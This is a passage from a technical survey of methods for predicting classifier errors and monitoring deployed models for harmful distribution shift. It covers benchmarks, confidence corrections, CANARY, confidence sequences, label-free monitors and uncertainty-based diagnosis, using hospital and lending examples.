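### The large comparisons of 2022 to 2024

Until 2022, researchers usually tested error-prediction scores on a few datasets and against methods from their own branch of the field. Jaeger and colleagues built a common benchmark, FD-Shifts, with six image datasets. They tested scores from four branches on ordinary test images, images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, images of unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and images of entirely new classes. No method beat the confidence baseline across all these tests.

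One of the methods was ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues' second-stage network. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the smaller type of network in the study. The last column shows results for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the class probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off.

| Test images | Confidence | ConfidNet | Confidence with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
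| Wildlife photographs | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| Wildlife photographs, shifted | 69.5 | 144 | 65.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| Camelyon17, shifted | 143 | 132 | 151 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 93.0 | 88.8 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 289 | 290 | 269 |

ConfidNet beat plain confidence on CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17, although the Camelyon17 results varied a lot between training runs. On the wildlife photographs, its AURC (lower is better) was more than twice that of plain confidence, so testing only on CIFAR-10 would have led to the wrong choice for that dataset.

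The dropout column also shows why the choice of measure matters. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher error AUROC than confidence with dropout, but dropout had a lower AURC because it made the classifier more accurate. Dropout is therefore the better choice for someone building a classifier. A hospital with a frozen detector can't gain that accuracy, so the AUROC comparison is more relevant to it.

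FD-Shifts also included scores meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty and others meant to isolate aleatoric uncertainty. Under shift, the epistemic scores didn't show the expected advantage on unfamiliar images, which is a reason to be cautious about splitting a risk score into such parts.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure. Two years later, Traub and several of the same researchers proposed AUGRC instead. They scored 13 methods in the FD-Shifts framework with both, and the two measures gave different top threes on five of the six datasets.

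Galil and colleagues measured how well the confidence baseline ranked the errors of 523 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Error AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85, and had almost no correlation with accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But its accuracy among accepted answers did not exceed 95% at any coverage, while the transformer's exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A user who needs 95% accuracy among accepted answers would therefore have to choose the transformer over EfficientNet, despite its lower overall accuracy and worse AURC.

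Cattelan and Silva then asked how far a simple correction could fix this poor ranking. Their best method starts from the network's raw outputs, one per class. It subtracts their average, divides by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. It needs labelled images only to choose one setting, and fewer than 500 were enough on ImageNet. A buyer who receives the full probability vector instead of the raw outputs can also use this method.

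Corrections substantially improved confidence estimates in 58 of the 84 networks tested. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the correction cut normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17. It also made a 2% error rate among accepted answers possible at 55.3% coverage, when no level of coverage had achieved that rate before. In the other 26 networks, none of the corrections tested made a worthwhile difference.

The gains also held under data shifts not used in tuning. A ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of clean images correctly but only 58.9% of moderately damaged ones. On the damaged images, with plain confidence, accuracy among accepted answers returned to 80.8% only when coverage fell to 52.3%. The corrected score, tuned only on clean images, reached the same accuracy at 58.6% coverage.

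*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports similar results for tabular data. Plain confidence was one of the two best methods on tabular datasets with two classes. Across the tabular and image datasets, the differences between the leading methods were not statistically significant.

### Why confidence was so hard to beat

A network trained to give the true class a high probability already learns the quantity that Chow's rule uses. Cattelan and Silva point out that the network would normally learn any simple adjustment that improved those probabilities during training, so a later correction would have little to add. The network also learns its confidence from every training label, whereas a second-stage model may have only a few hundred errors to learn from.

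Many modern networks are tuned for accuracy instead of good probabilities, which leaves room to improve the probabilities. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with the most to gain tended to be underconfident, although overconfidence is usually blamed. They suspect the cause is training techniques that replace a definite label with a softer one, such as "90% cat". Galil and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Temperature scaling improved error AUROC in most of their networks, and it tended to help those whose probabilities it made sharper. Rabanser and Papernot saw little benefit from temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, perhaps because their networks were not underconfident.

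Corrected confidence is therefore a better baseline than raw confidence. It needs only one tuned setting, and a second-stage model that outperforms raw confidence but not corrected confidence may have learned nothing more than the correction.

### CANARY: measuring what confidence leaves out

Shin and Kim's score, CANARY, adds a small amount of new information to confidence instead of replacing it. It builds on an experiment with the network's features, the numbers that feed its final layer. Used alone as a score, the distance from an image to known examples had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher when the examples came from the predicted class than when they came from all classes. Combining the distance with confidence shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points, because confidence already reflects how well an image fits its predicted class. This may also be why adding a distance to confidence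 didn't help in ShiftGuard.

CANARY therefore removes the part of the features that confidence mostly captures and measures distance in the rest:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, this leaves 256 numbers per image, called the residual.
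3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual in the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance to a percentile s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert confidence to a percentile s_m in the same way, so that high values of both suggest a correct answer.
5. Combine them as w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r), with the weight w chosen on clean validation images.

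Suppose an image's confidence is at the 60th percentile, but only 2% of correctly classified images have a more unusual residual. With w = 0.95, the combined score is equivalent to the 51st percentile, slightly below confidence alone. With w = 0.70, it is equivalent to the 22nd percentile, which moves the image well up the list for checking.

Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 shifted image sets. Seventy-five sets contained ImageNet photographs with artificial damage (15 kinds at five strengths). The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. CANARY's excess AURC was at least as good as that of confidence in 382 of the 385 tests. Its error AUROC was at least as good in 379 tests and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six.

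The table lists the networks from the best confidence ranking on clean data to the worst, and gives gains in error AUROC. ObjectNet is a separate set of 16,825 photographs.

| Network | Confidence AUROC, clean images | Weight on confidence | Average gain, 77 sets | Gain, ImageNet-R | Gain, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.0012 | 0.0062 | 0.0018 |
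| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.0045 | 0.0146 | 0.0077 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.0079 | 0.0191 | 0.0146 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.0088 | 0.0280 | 0.0174 |

The average gains follow the headroom law, increasing as the ranking on clean data gets worse, so a developer can roughly predict the benefit before any shift occurs. This pattern holds between networks, but a hard shift doesn't guarantee a large gain. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's confidence was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.554, and CANARY raised it only to 0.556.

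The gains were small even for EfficientNet-B4, the network that benefited most. Its average AUGRC fell from 0.1553 to 0.1533, or about two fewer accepted errors per thousand images. For ViT-B/16, the reduction was 0.2 errors per thousand.

Passing 382 of 385 tests is limited evidence of improvement over confidence, because a weight of 1 would reproduce confidence exactly and pass all 385 with no gain. Two of the networks had a weight of 0.95. The tests also overlap heavily, because 375 of them use damaged versions of the same photographs. Still, avoiding results worse than confidence has some value. On the same tests, Trust Score, which also measures distances within classes, lost up to 0.13 of AUROC relative to confidence, and SIRC, the closest competitor, lost up to 0.04.

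Shin and Kim chose the weight using only clean images, but they used ImageNet-A results to argue for comparing each image with its predicted class, so ObjectNet, which they held out, is the fairer test. On ObjectNet, CANARY matched or beat confidence on all five networks, but it had the highest AUROC of the 20 methods only on EfficientNet-B4. The methods that beat it on some networks did worse than confidence on others.

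Further tests gave similar results. CANARY was at least as good as confidence in all 77 tests of DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, and in 136 of 150 tests on damaged CIFAR-100 images. With a larger vision transformer, CANARY was worse in 11 of 77 tests, by at most 0.0005.

These results support the claims that the method works when refitted for each network and that the fitted version still works under new data shifts. They don't show whether one fitted version transfers to another network, because each network gets its own residuals and weight. The repeated random seeds vary the choice of weight, but the experiments use only one trained copy of each network.

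The study's 19 comparison methods do not include Cattelan and Silva's corrected confidence or a logistic regression trained on error labels. The first omission matters more because CANARY gained most on networks whose confidence ranked predictions poorly, and a simple correction is most likely to help those networks. Some of CANARY's advantage on EfficientNet-B4 might disappear if confidence were corrected first.

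CANARY needs little storage or compute. On ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB and each image takes about 50 microseconds. But CANARY needs a classifier's internal features and training images, so a hospital that bought its detector can't use it. It also can't catch a shifted image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class, because neither the residual nor the confidence is then unusual.

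## Monitoring live predictions when labels are late or missing

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm only for a single look at the data, so a hospital that tests its bleeding detector every day needs a different method. If each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses only that day's scans, a detector whose accuracy never changes has a 79% chance of triggering at least one alarm within 30 days.

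Pooling all the scans so far doesn't solve the problem. The measured error rate still fluctuates around the true one, so every check is another chance to find it on the wrong side of the alarm threshold. With enough checks, a false alarm is certain. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard lower bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a preset sample size, but when they rechecked it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon rose above 10%.

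The hospital could apply a Bonferroni correction across its checks, as it did across its thresholds, but the bound would be looser than necessary because the correction doesn't account for the overlap between today's pooled data and yesterday's. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with a stated probability. The hospital can then check after every scan without raising the chance of a false alarm.

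### A bound that holds at every look

Imaginary bets are one way to build a confidence sequence. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the detector's error rate is above 10%. It starts with $1 and, after each labelled scan, multiplies its money by 1.9 if the detector was wrong and by 0.9 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the hospital loses money on average.

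Under Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, a player who starts a fair or losing game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the hospital raises an alarm at $20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. If the true error rate is 20%, the money reaches $20 after about 75 scans on average.

The confidence sequence comes from playing the same kind of game against every possible error rate. Its lower bound is the lowest error rate that the bets haven't yet ruled out. This version assumes the error rate on live scans stays constant. If the rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.

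### When the true answers arrive

Their monitor has three steps:

1. Use old labelled cases to compute an upper bound U on the old error rate.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, update the lower bound L on the live error rate.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, provided the cases are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. The monitor can therefore detect concept shift, which a score based on inputs alone can't.

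The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, displaced or overlaid with a zigzag. Only the displaced digits consistently triggered the alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. An older method, the conformal test martingale, tests for any departure from a stable stream. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, it behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one.

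Because the monitor averages over all scans since the start, it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose the detector has a 5% error rate on its first 9,000 scans and a 20% error rate after that. The running average doesn't pass 10% until another 4,500 scans have arrived. The hospital could start a new test at every scan and raise an alarm when any of them does, but this gives a weaker guarantee, that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ scans, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. With δ = 0.05 that is 20 scans, so a hospital that wants at least 10,000 would need δ = 0.0001.

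The false-alarm guarantee also holds when labels arrive late, but the warning is delayed too. Because the bank defines default over 12 months, it can't react to today's loans until next year.

### Counting flags instead of errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this monitor to streams without labels by using a second-stage model in place of the missing answers. For the bank, the procedure would go like this:

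1. Train an error estimator to predict the classifier's loss on each loan from the application form.
2. On other labelled loans, choose a cut-off above which the estimator's score counts as a flag. The best cut-off flags as many high-error loans as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags. (With right-or-wrong labels, a high-error loan is one that the classifier got wrong.)
3. Record how many of these loans were false flags, as a share of all loans.
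4. On the live stream, use a confidence sequence to compute a lower bound on the share of loans with flags, then subtract the old share of false flags.
5. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds an upper bound on the old error rate, plus any tolerance.

The subtraction in step 4 turns a count of flags into a lower bound on errors only if false flags don't become more common in live use. An invented example shows what happens under three shifts, leaving out the margins for chance variation and using a tolerance of zero.

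| Share of all loans | Old loans | More hard cases | More false flags | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, classifier wrong | 6.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Flag, classifier right | 1.5% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| No flag, classifier wrong | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| True error rate | 10.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| All flags minus 1.5% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Alarm (above 10%) | no | yes, correctly | yes, falsely | no, wrongly |

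The false alarm might come from an advertising campaign that attracts applicants with irregular incomes, whom the estimator flags but the classifier handles well. In the recession column, the forms and flags look the same as before, but twice as many of the classifier's answers are wrong. This concept shift doesn't break the assumption, because false flags have become rarer. However, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed ones.

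False flags also become more common in the "more hard cases" column, but the alarm there is correct. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers this case with a weaker assumption, which allows the share of false flags to rise by up to the share of errors without a flag, here 3.2%. The false-alarm column violates this weaker assumption too.

In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the original assumption held in about half of the shifts. In the other half, the share of false flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

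### How well the flags worked

The error estimators in these experiments were poor. On tabular data, their R-squared was below about 0.3, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. The flags still caught 40% to 90% of high-error cases. After the shifts, false flags were usually less than 25% of all flags, though occasionally 40%. The monitor only has to separate high errors from low ones, which is easier than predicting their size.

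In their main test, Amoukou and colleagues trained random forests on data that excluded some groups, then gradually brought those groups back in the live stream. The monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the estimator's predictions detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of monitor, given the true errors, raised an alarm. The 83% therefore measures agreement with a monitor that has labels. This definition also gave the two methods different targets. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the flag-based monitor and only 1,218 for the averaging one, so the 83% and 67% aren't directly comparable.

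Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate forest on each US state's 2014 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each forest to data from other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 cases after the shift began. Any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts probably did little damage.

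All these results come from a second version of the monitor, which has a lower alarm threshold. It compares the live figure with the old share of correctly flagged errors (6.5% in the table) instead of the full error rate (10%). The guarantee then no longer covers the total error rate, since flagged errors can rise while unflagged errors fall. The stricter version had fewer false alarms on the census data (0.4%) but much less power, and it detected none of the shifts in a set of California house prices.

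### Making models disagree

Other label-free monitors check for disagreement between models. Detectron (2023), like Dis², trains new classifiers to agree with the base classifier on old data and disagree with it on a new batch. It raises an alarm when they disagree unusually often. Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own monitor on health-survey data. With 2,000 live cases, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 40%, with 2% false alarms. After 8,593 cases, their monitor detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

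Training new classifiers for every batch also takes a lot of computation. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with D3M, which gives a neural network a Bayesian last layer, one with a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. D3M samples many versions of this layer, measures how often each disagrees with the network's usual answers on the new batch, and records the highest rate. It does the same for many batches of old data and raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is higher than 90% of the old batches' rates.

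With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected the drop in accuracy in 69% of tests on heart-disease records, 74% on CIFAR-10.1 and 99% on Camelyon17. Detectron detected it in 82%, 83% and 96%. D3M's heart-disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. On hospital records, a network that predicted deaths within 14 days kept its accuracy after 2018, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a network trained on patients aged 18 to 52 predicted outcomes for other age groups, its accuracy fell, and D3M raised the alarm.

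*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tabular foundation models, which are large networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and then classify new data from a set of labelled examples, without further training. The monitor, called CALD, briefly trains the network's final part to classify a small labelled set, the anchor, correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on the new batch.

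The anchor loss stays high if the batch resembles the anchor, because the two tasks conflict, but it falls if the batch is unfamiliar, because the network can then contradict its own predictions on the batch without performing worse on the anchor. An unusually low anchor loss therefore triggers the alarm.

The experiments used 14 shifts, and those that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points counted as harmful. The table averages the published rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. TabICL and TabPFN are foundation models, and the last row shows an alarm based on the highest class probability.

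| Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence baseline | 95% | 45% |

CALD with TabICL detected harmful shifts as well as the baseline did and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. It still raised an alarm every time on two of the harmless shifts. One of these, in bank-marketing data, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off for harm. Accuracy rose on the other, which was in records of diabetes patients.

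CALD's theory guarantees detection only for extreme shifts, and the condition for that guarantee held on none of the ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. The conflict between the two tasks still weakened under shift on nine of them, so the explanation seems right even where the theorem doesn't apply.

| | Amoukou and colleagues | D3M | CALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Its answers on labelled cases | Its last layer must be Bayesian | Its weights |
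| False-alarm limit | Whole stream, if false flags don't become more common | One batch of familiar data | One batch of familiar data |
| Concept shift | Can miss it | Theory assumes none | Outside its scope |

The limits for single batches bring back the problem of repeated testing. A hospital that ran D3M every week at its 10% setting would expect about five false alarms a year on unchanged data. CALD's limit with the published settings is about 7% per batch, or up to three or four false alarms a year. (The guarantee also requires a learning rate fixed in advance, whereas the main results used one chosen with the help of known shifts.)

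Running a monitor on control streams that contain no shift shows how often it raises false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) paired each of 800 test streams with such a control, for four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The monitor detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised an alarm on 5.6% of the controls. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, so a rate measured on one classifier may not apply to another.

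### Spending a small labelling budget

None of these label-free monitors can reliably detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the two-worlds example, so the hospital should keep labelling some scans. Risk scores can help it choose which ones. Suppose the second-stage model rates 1,000 of this month's 10,000 scans as high-risk and the other 9,000 as low-risk, and radiologists check 100 random scans from each group. They find 30 errors in the high-risk sample and one in the low-risk sample.

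The raw error rate is 31/200, or 15.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many risky scans. Weighting each group by its share of all scans gives

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%.

The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.4 for 200 scans chosen at random from the whole month. A random sample would need about 370 labels to be as precise, and it would include only about 14 errors. The 200 scans labeled here included 31 errors, which radiologists can correct and the hospital can use for training.

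Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. One more error there would raise the estimate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 points for one more in the high-risk group. The estimate would therefore be most precise if the hospital checked about 70 high-risk scans and 130 low-risk ones.

The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the risk scores are useless, as long as the hospital picks scans at random within each group. Poor scores only make it less precise. If both groups had a 3.9% error rate, the standard error of the 100/100 split would be about 1.8 points, larger than for a purely random sample. The low-risk sample also serves as the random audit the hospital needs after launch.

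Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor can also take these estimates as input. Each month's weighted rate lies between 0 and 1 and is correct on average, so the same confidence sequence applies.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to a stream. In each round, another model predicts the missing labels, a small labelled sample corrects the error rate estimated from these predictions, and the corrected rate is added to a confidence sequence. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictions are, but every round needs some true labels.

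### When to refit the second-stage model

The hospital should refit its second-stage model after any update to the detector, because the old error labels describe the old version's mistakes. If the new version reads calcifications correctly but misses more faint bleeds, the old second-stage model will send radiologists the wrong scans.

The hospital can refit the detector without waiting for new labels. It can get error labels by running the new version of the classifier on its stored labelled scans and comparing the answers with the known diagnoses. It should ask whether the manufacturer trained the update on any of these scans. It also needs a new threshold, reference error rate and confidence sequence, since the old ones were for the previous detector.

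A vendor may not announce every update, but the hospital can catch many of them by running the same few hundred stored scans through the detector every week. If the detector normally gives the same output for the same scan, a different output means something in the system has changed.

Schirmer and colleagues monitor classifiers that update themselves on each new batch of unlabelled data. These updates can keep a network accurate for longer, but they can also make its accuracy collapse to almost zero. The monitor uses the network's own confidence instead of an error estimator. After every update, it runs the new network on the stored labelled cases and chooses a new cut-off for raising a flag. This corrects for changes in the network, but the stored cases can't show how well the cut-off works on shifted data.

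A self-updating classifier can also hide a shift from a monitor that has labels. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studies tree-based classifiers that learn from a stream. The classifiers' gradual updates absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors that an outside monitor uses to detect a shift. The first replacement of a tree removed only 0.71% of the excess errors but lowered the monitor's detection rate by 31 percentage points. After such updates, the classifier may have recovered, but a second-stage model trained on its earlier mistakes is out of date, and no alarm will signal this. The hospital should therefore treat updates to the classifier as a reason to refit the second-stage model.

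Even if the detector never changes, the second-stage model can become outdated as patients and scanners change. Labelled samples from the two risk groups help reveal this. If the error rate in the low-risk group rises from 1% to 4%, the second-stage model is missing a new kind of error. If the rates rise in both groups but stay far apart, the ranking still works and recalibration may be enough. The hospital should find the cause of the shift before refitting anything, because the problem may be a broken scanner that needs repair.

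### A monitor for a commercial bleeding detector

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring. Most existing monitoring consists of laborious reviews of small labelled samples, long after the predictions were made. The brief recommends the ensemble monitor that Fang and colleagues built for the commercial bleeding detector. They tested it on stored scans, which shows what it could have caught but not how radiologists would respond to its warnings during a shift.

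Fang and colleagues' monitor warns the radiologist about a "bleeding" answer if at most two of the five networks agree with the detector, and about a "no bleeding" answer only if none agrees. The researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every error they reviewed. With bleeds in 5% of scans, warnings about "bleeding" answers improved accuracy by 38% in relative terms and led to an unnecessary review in only 0.14% of cases. Warnings about "no bleeding" answers improved it by 0.41% and led to unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases. These warnings were worthwhile only when 30% of scans showed a bleed.

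Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement by day, week or month as a sign of changing accuracy, but they didn't test this. Their published counts, which allow a rough check, imply that the detector missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 other scans. All five networks agreed with the detector on 57% of the scans with a bleed and 54% of those without one.

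Suppose the share of scans with a bleed rises from 5% to 30%, and these rates stay the same. The detector's error rate would rise from 5.6% to 14.8%, but the share of scans with full agreement would rise only from 54% to 55%. On a chart of overall agreement, the detector would therefore appear to improve slightly even though its error rate had nearly tripled. The share of "bleeding" answers would rise from about 6.5% to 20.5%, so a hospital that monitors agreement should chart that share as well.

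## Finding the cause of predicted failures and choosing a remedy

When a monitor warns that a hospital's bleed detector is failing, the hospital still has to find out why, because each cause needs a different remedy. If faint bleeds and harmless shadows look the same on a scan, more training data won't help the detector tell them apart, so a radiologist should take those cases and perhaps order another test. If the scans come from a kind of scanner missing from the training data, training on labelled scans from that kind of scanner should help. If the detector keeps making the same mistake on scans like those it was trained on, the hospital needs a better model. If a software fault has cropped the images, the hospital should repair the software rather than change the detector.

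Lahoti and colleagues designed the Risk Advisor to distinguish between noise, unfamiliar inputs and systematic errors. They treat high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of noise, high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, and a high error probability p as a sign of systematic errors by a classifier too simple for its task. None of these signals is specific to corrupted inputs.

### Artificial data with known causes

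Lahoti and colleagues tested the signals on three artificial datasets, each with one cause of error.

- **Unfamiliar inputs:** They trained a small neural network on one cluster of points and tested it on two. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the side with the new cluster and between 0 and 0.2 on the other.
- **Noise:** They added random scatter to two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Aleatoric uncertainty was high where the crescents overlapped.
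- **Systematic errors:** They fitted logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, to one ring of points inside another. The error probability was high where the straight boundary put points in the wrong class.

Each signal therefore rose when its cause was present. A diagnosis also requires the other signals to stay low, and the results don't show this, because each test comes with a map of the matching signal only. (Another illustration maps all three signals on a dataset with mixed causes, but it gives no count of correct diagnoses.)

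Lahoti and colleagues could not run such a test on real data, where they say it is difficult to establish which errors come from noise and which from the classifier's limitations. They could check only whether epistemic uncertainty identifies inputs from a group missing from the training data.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

The evaluation used the four tabular tasks with a built-in shift and mixed equal numbers of familiar and new cases. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen new case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Each range covers the results for four base classifiers.

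| Task | New group | Classifier's own score | Trust Score | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Red wine | 0.25–0.84 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.81–0.91 |
| Heart disease | Patients from elsewhere | 0.55–0.67 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Bar exam | Black students | 0.61–0.68 | 0.62–0.68 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Census income | Women | 0.42–0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48–0.57 |

Epistemic uncertainty beat both alternatives in 13 of the 16 pairings. It lost to the random forest's own epistemic score on wine and census income, and to both alternatives for the neural network on heart disease. On census income it was close to guessing. Lahoti and colleagues wrote in the 2021 paper that the AUROC was always above 0.5, although their table included an AUROC of 0.48. In the journal version they changed this to "in most cases" but still described the census results as slightly above 0.5.

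Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the census data's complicated features hide the difference between men and women. The choice of decision trees may also matter, because a tree can't split on a column that never varies in its training data. The ten models were trained only on men, so they would have ignored any column for sex, the clearest sign that a case was new. A hospital would have the same problem if a new scanner appeared only as a new code in one column.

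A simpler way to find unfamiliar inputs is to train a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new batch, as Elder and colleagues did with random forests. This classifier needs no error labels, and it can use a column that has only just started to vary. It would probably separate red wine from white almost perfectly, because their chemical measurements differ so much.

The heart-disease results need extra caution because some of the supposedly new patients come from a file called Statlog, which appears to be a reformatted part of the Cleveland data used for training. No method could recognise those patients as unfamiliar.

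Classifiers can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. Adding women to the census test raised error rates only slightly, so the classifiers got most of the new cases right. The hospital should label a few unfamiliar scans before paying for a new training set.

### Choosing cases for retraining

Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty helps choose new training data. They started with a logistic regression and a separate pool of labelled cases, then repeatedly added the pool's highest-ranked cases to the training data and retrained. They measured accuracy only on the new group.

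On heart disease, adding 20% of the pool raised accuracy from about 0.6 to 0.9. With the other selection methods (the classifier's confidence, Trust Score and random selection), accuracy stayed around 0.7 even after adding 40%. On wine quality, adding 10% of the pool raised accuracy by ten percentage points, which the other methods didn't achieve with 40%. The gains on census income and the bar exam were smaller.

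The papers don't report how much of the pool came from the new group. If the pool mixed old and new patients, selecting by epistemic uncertainty may have worked better partly because it picked more of the new ones. A hospital that already knows which scans come from the new scanner could pick those patients without any score. The experiment also used only logistic regression, and an already trained neural network might respond differently to a few extra cases.

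Independent evidence supports using epistemic uncertainty this way. The same formula, known as BALD, is a popular rule for choosing which cases to label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that BALD chose more useful training cases than total uncertainty did. In the same settings, however, BALD tended to be worse than total uncertainty at estimating how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. The paper suggests that BALD works because it tracks what a model would learn from the next label. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be useful for choosing data even when it is a poor guide to the cause of an error.

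### How the signals can point to the wrong remedy

Boosted trees can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs because their predictions stay constant beyond the last split. If the highest income among the bank's training loans is $200,000, an applicant who earns $2 million gets the same epistemic uncertainty as an otherwise identical one who earns $200,000. If the classifier made no errors among the richest training applicants, all ten models will probably predict a low risk of error for the $2 million applicant.

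In the artificial test with two clusters, the ten models probably disagreed near the edge of the training data, and the disagreement extended into the empty region beyond. Models may not disagree at the edge, particularly when they differ only in their random seed.

Relying on uncertainty about the error label can also lead to the wrong remedy. For a smudged image that could equally well be any of the ten digits, a good second-stage model would give an error probability of p = 0.9, for which the entropy is only 0.47 bits. Such low entropy suggests a systematic error, for which the remedy under the Risk Advisor's rules is a better classifier, but no classifier could tell which digit the image shows.

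The opposite mistake is to treat fixable errors as noise. Suppose a badly trained loan classifier is wrong on 20% of applications, in a pattern too complex for the second-stage model to learn. All ten models predict a 0.2 probability of error for every application, so aleatoric uncertainty is 0.72 bits and epistemic uncertainty is 0. The errors look like noise, so the bank would send the applications to its loan officers, although a better classifier might get most of them right.

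### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

The aleatoric part should measure only noise, but it also depends on how much the model has learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two datasets. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. A hospital with few labelled scans could therefore conclude that its errors are irreducible when more data would reduce them.

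The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the estimation method. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons, which were not in the training data. Both kinds of uncertainty rose with an ensemble of separately trained networks. With a Laplace approximation, which varies the weights of a single network, almost all the increase was epistemic.

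In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between aleatoric and epistemic estimates for 12 methods on ImageNet. A correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. When the two estimates rank cases almost identically, they don't help much in choosing a remedy for a particular case.

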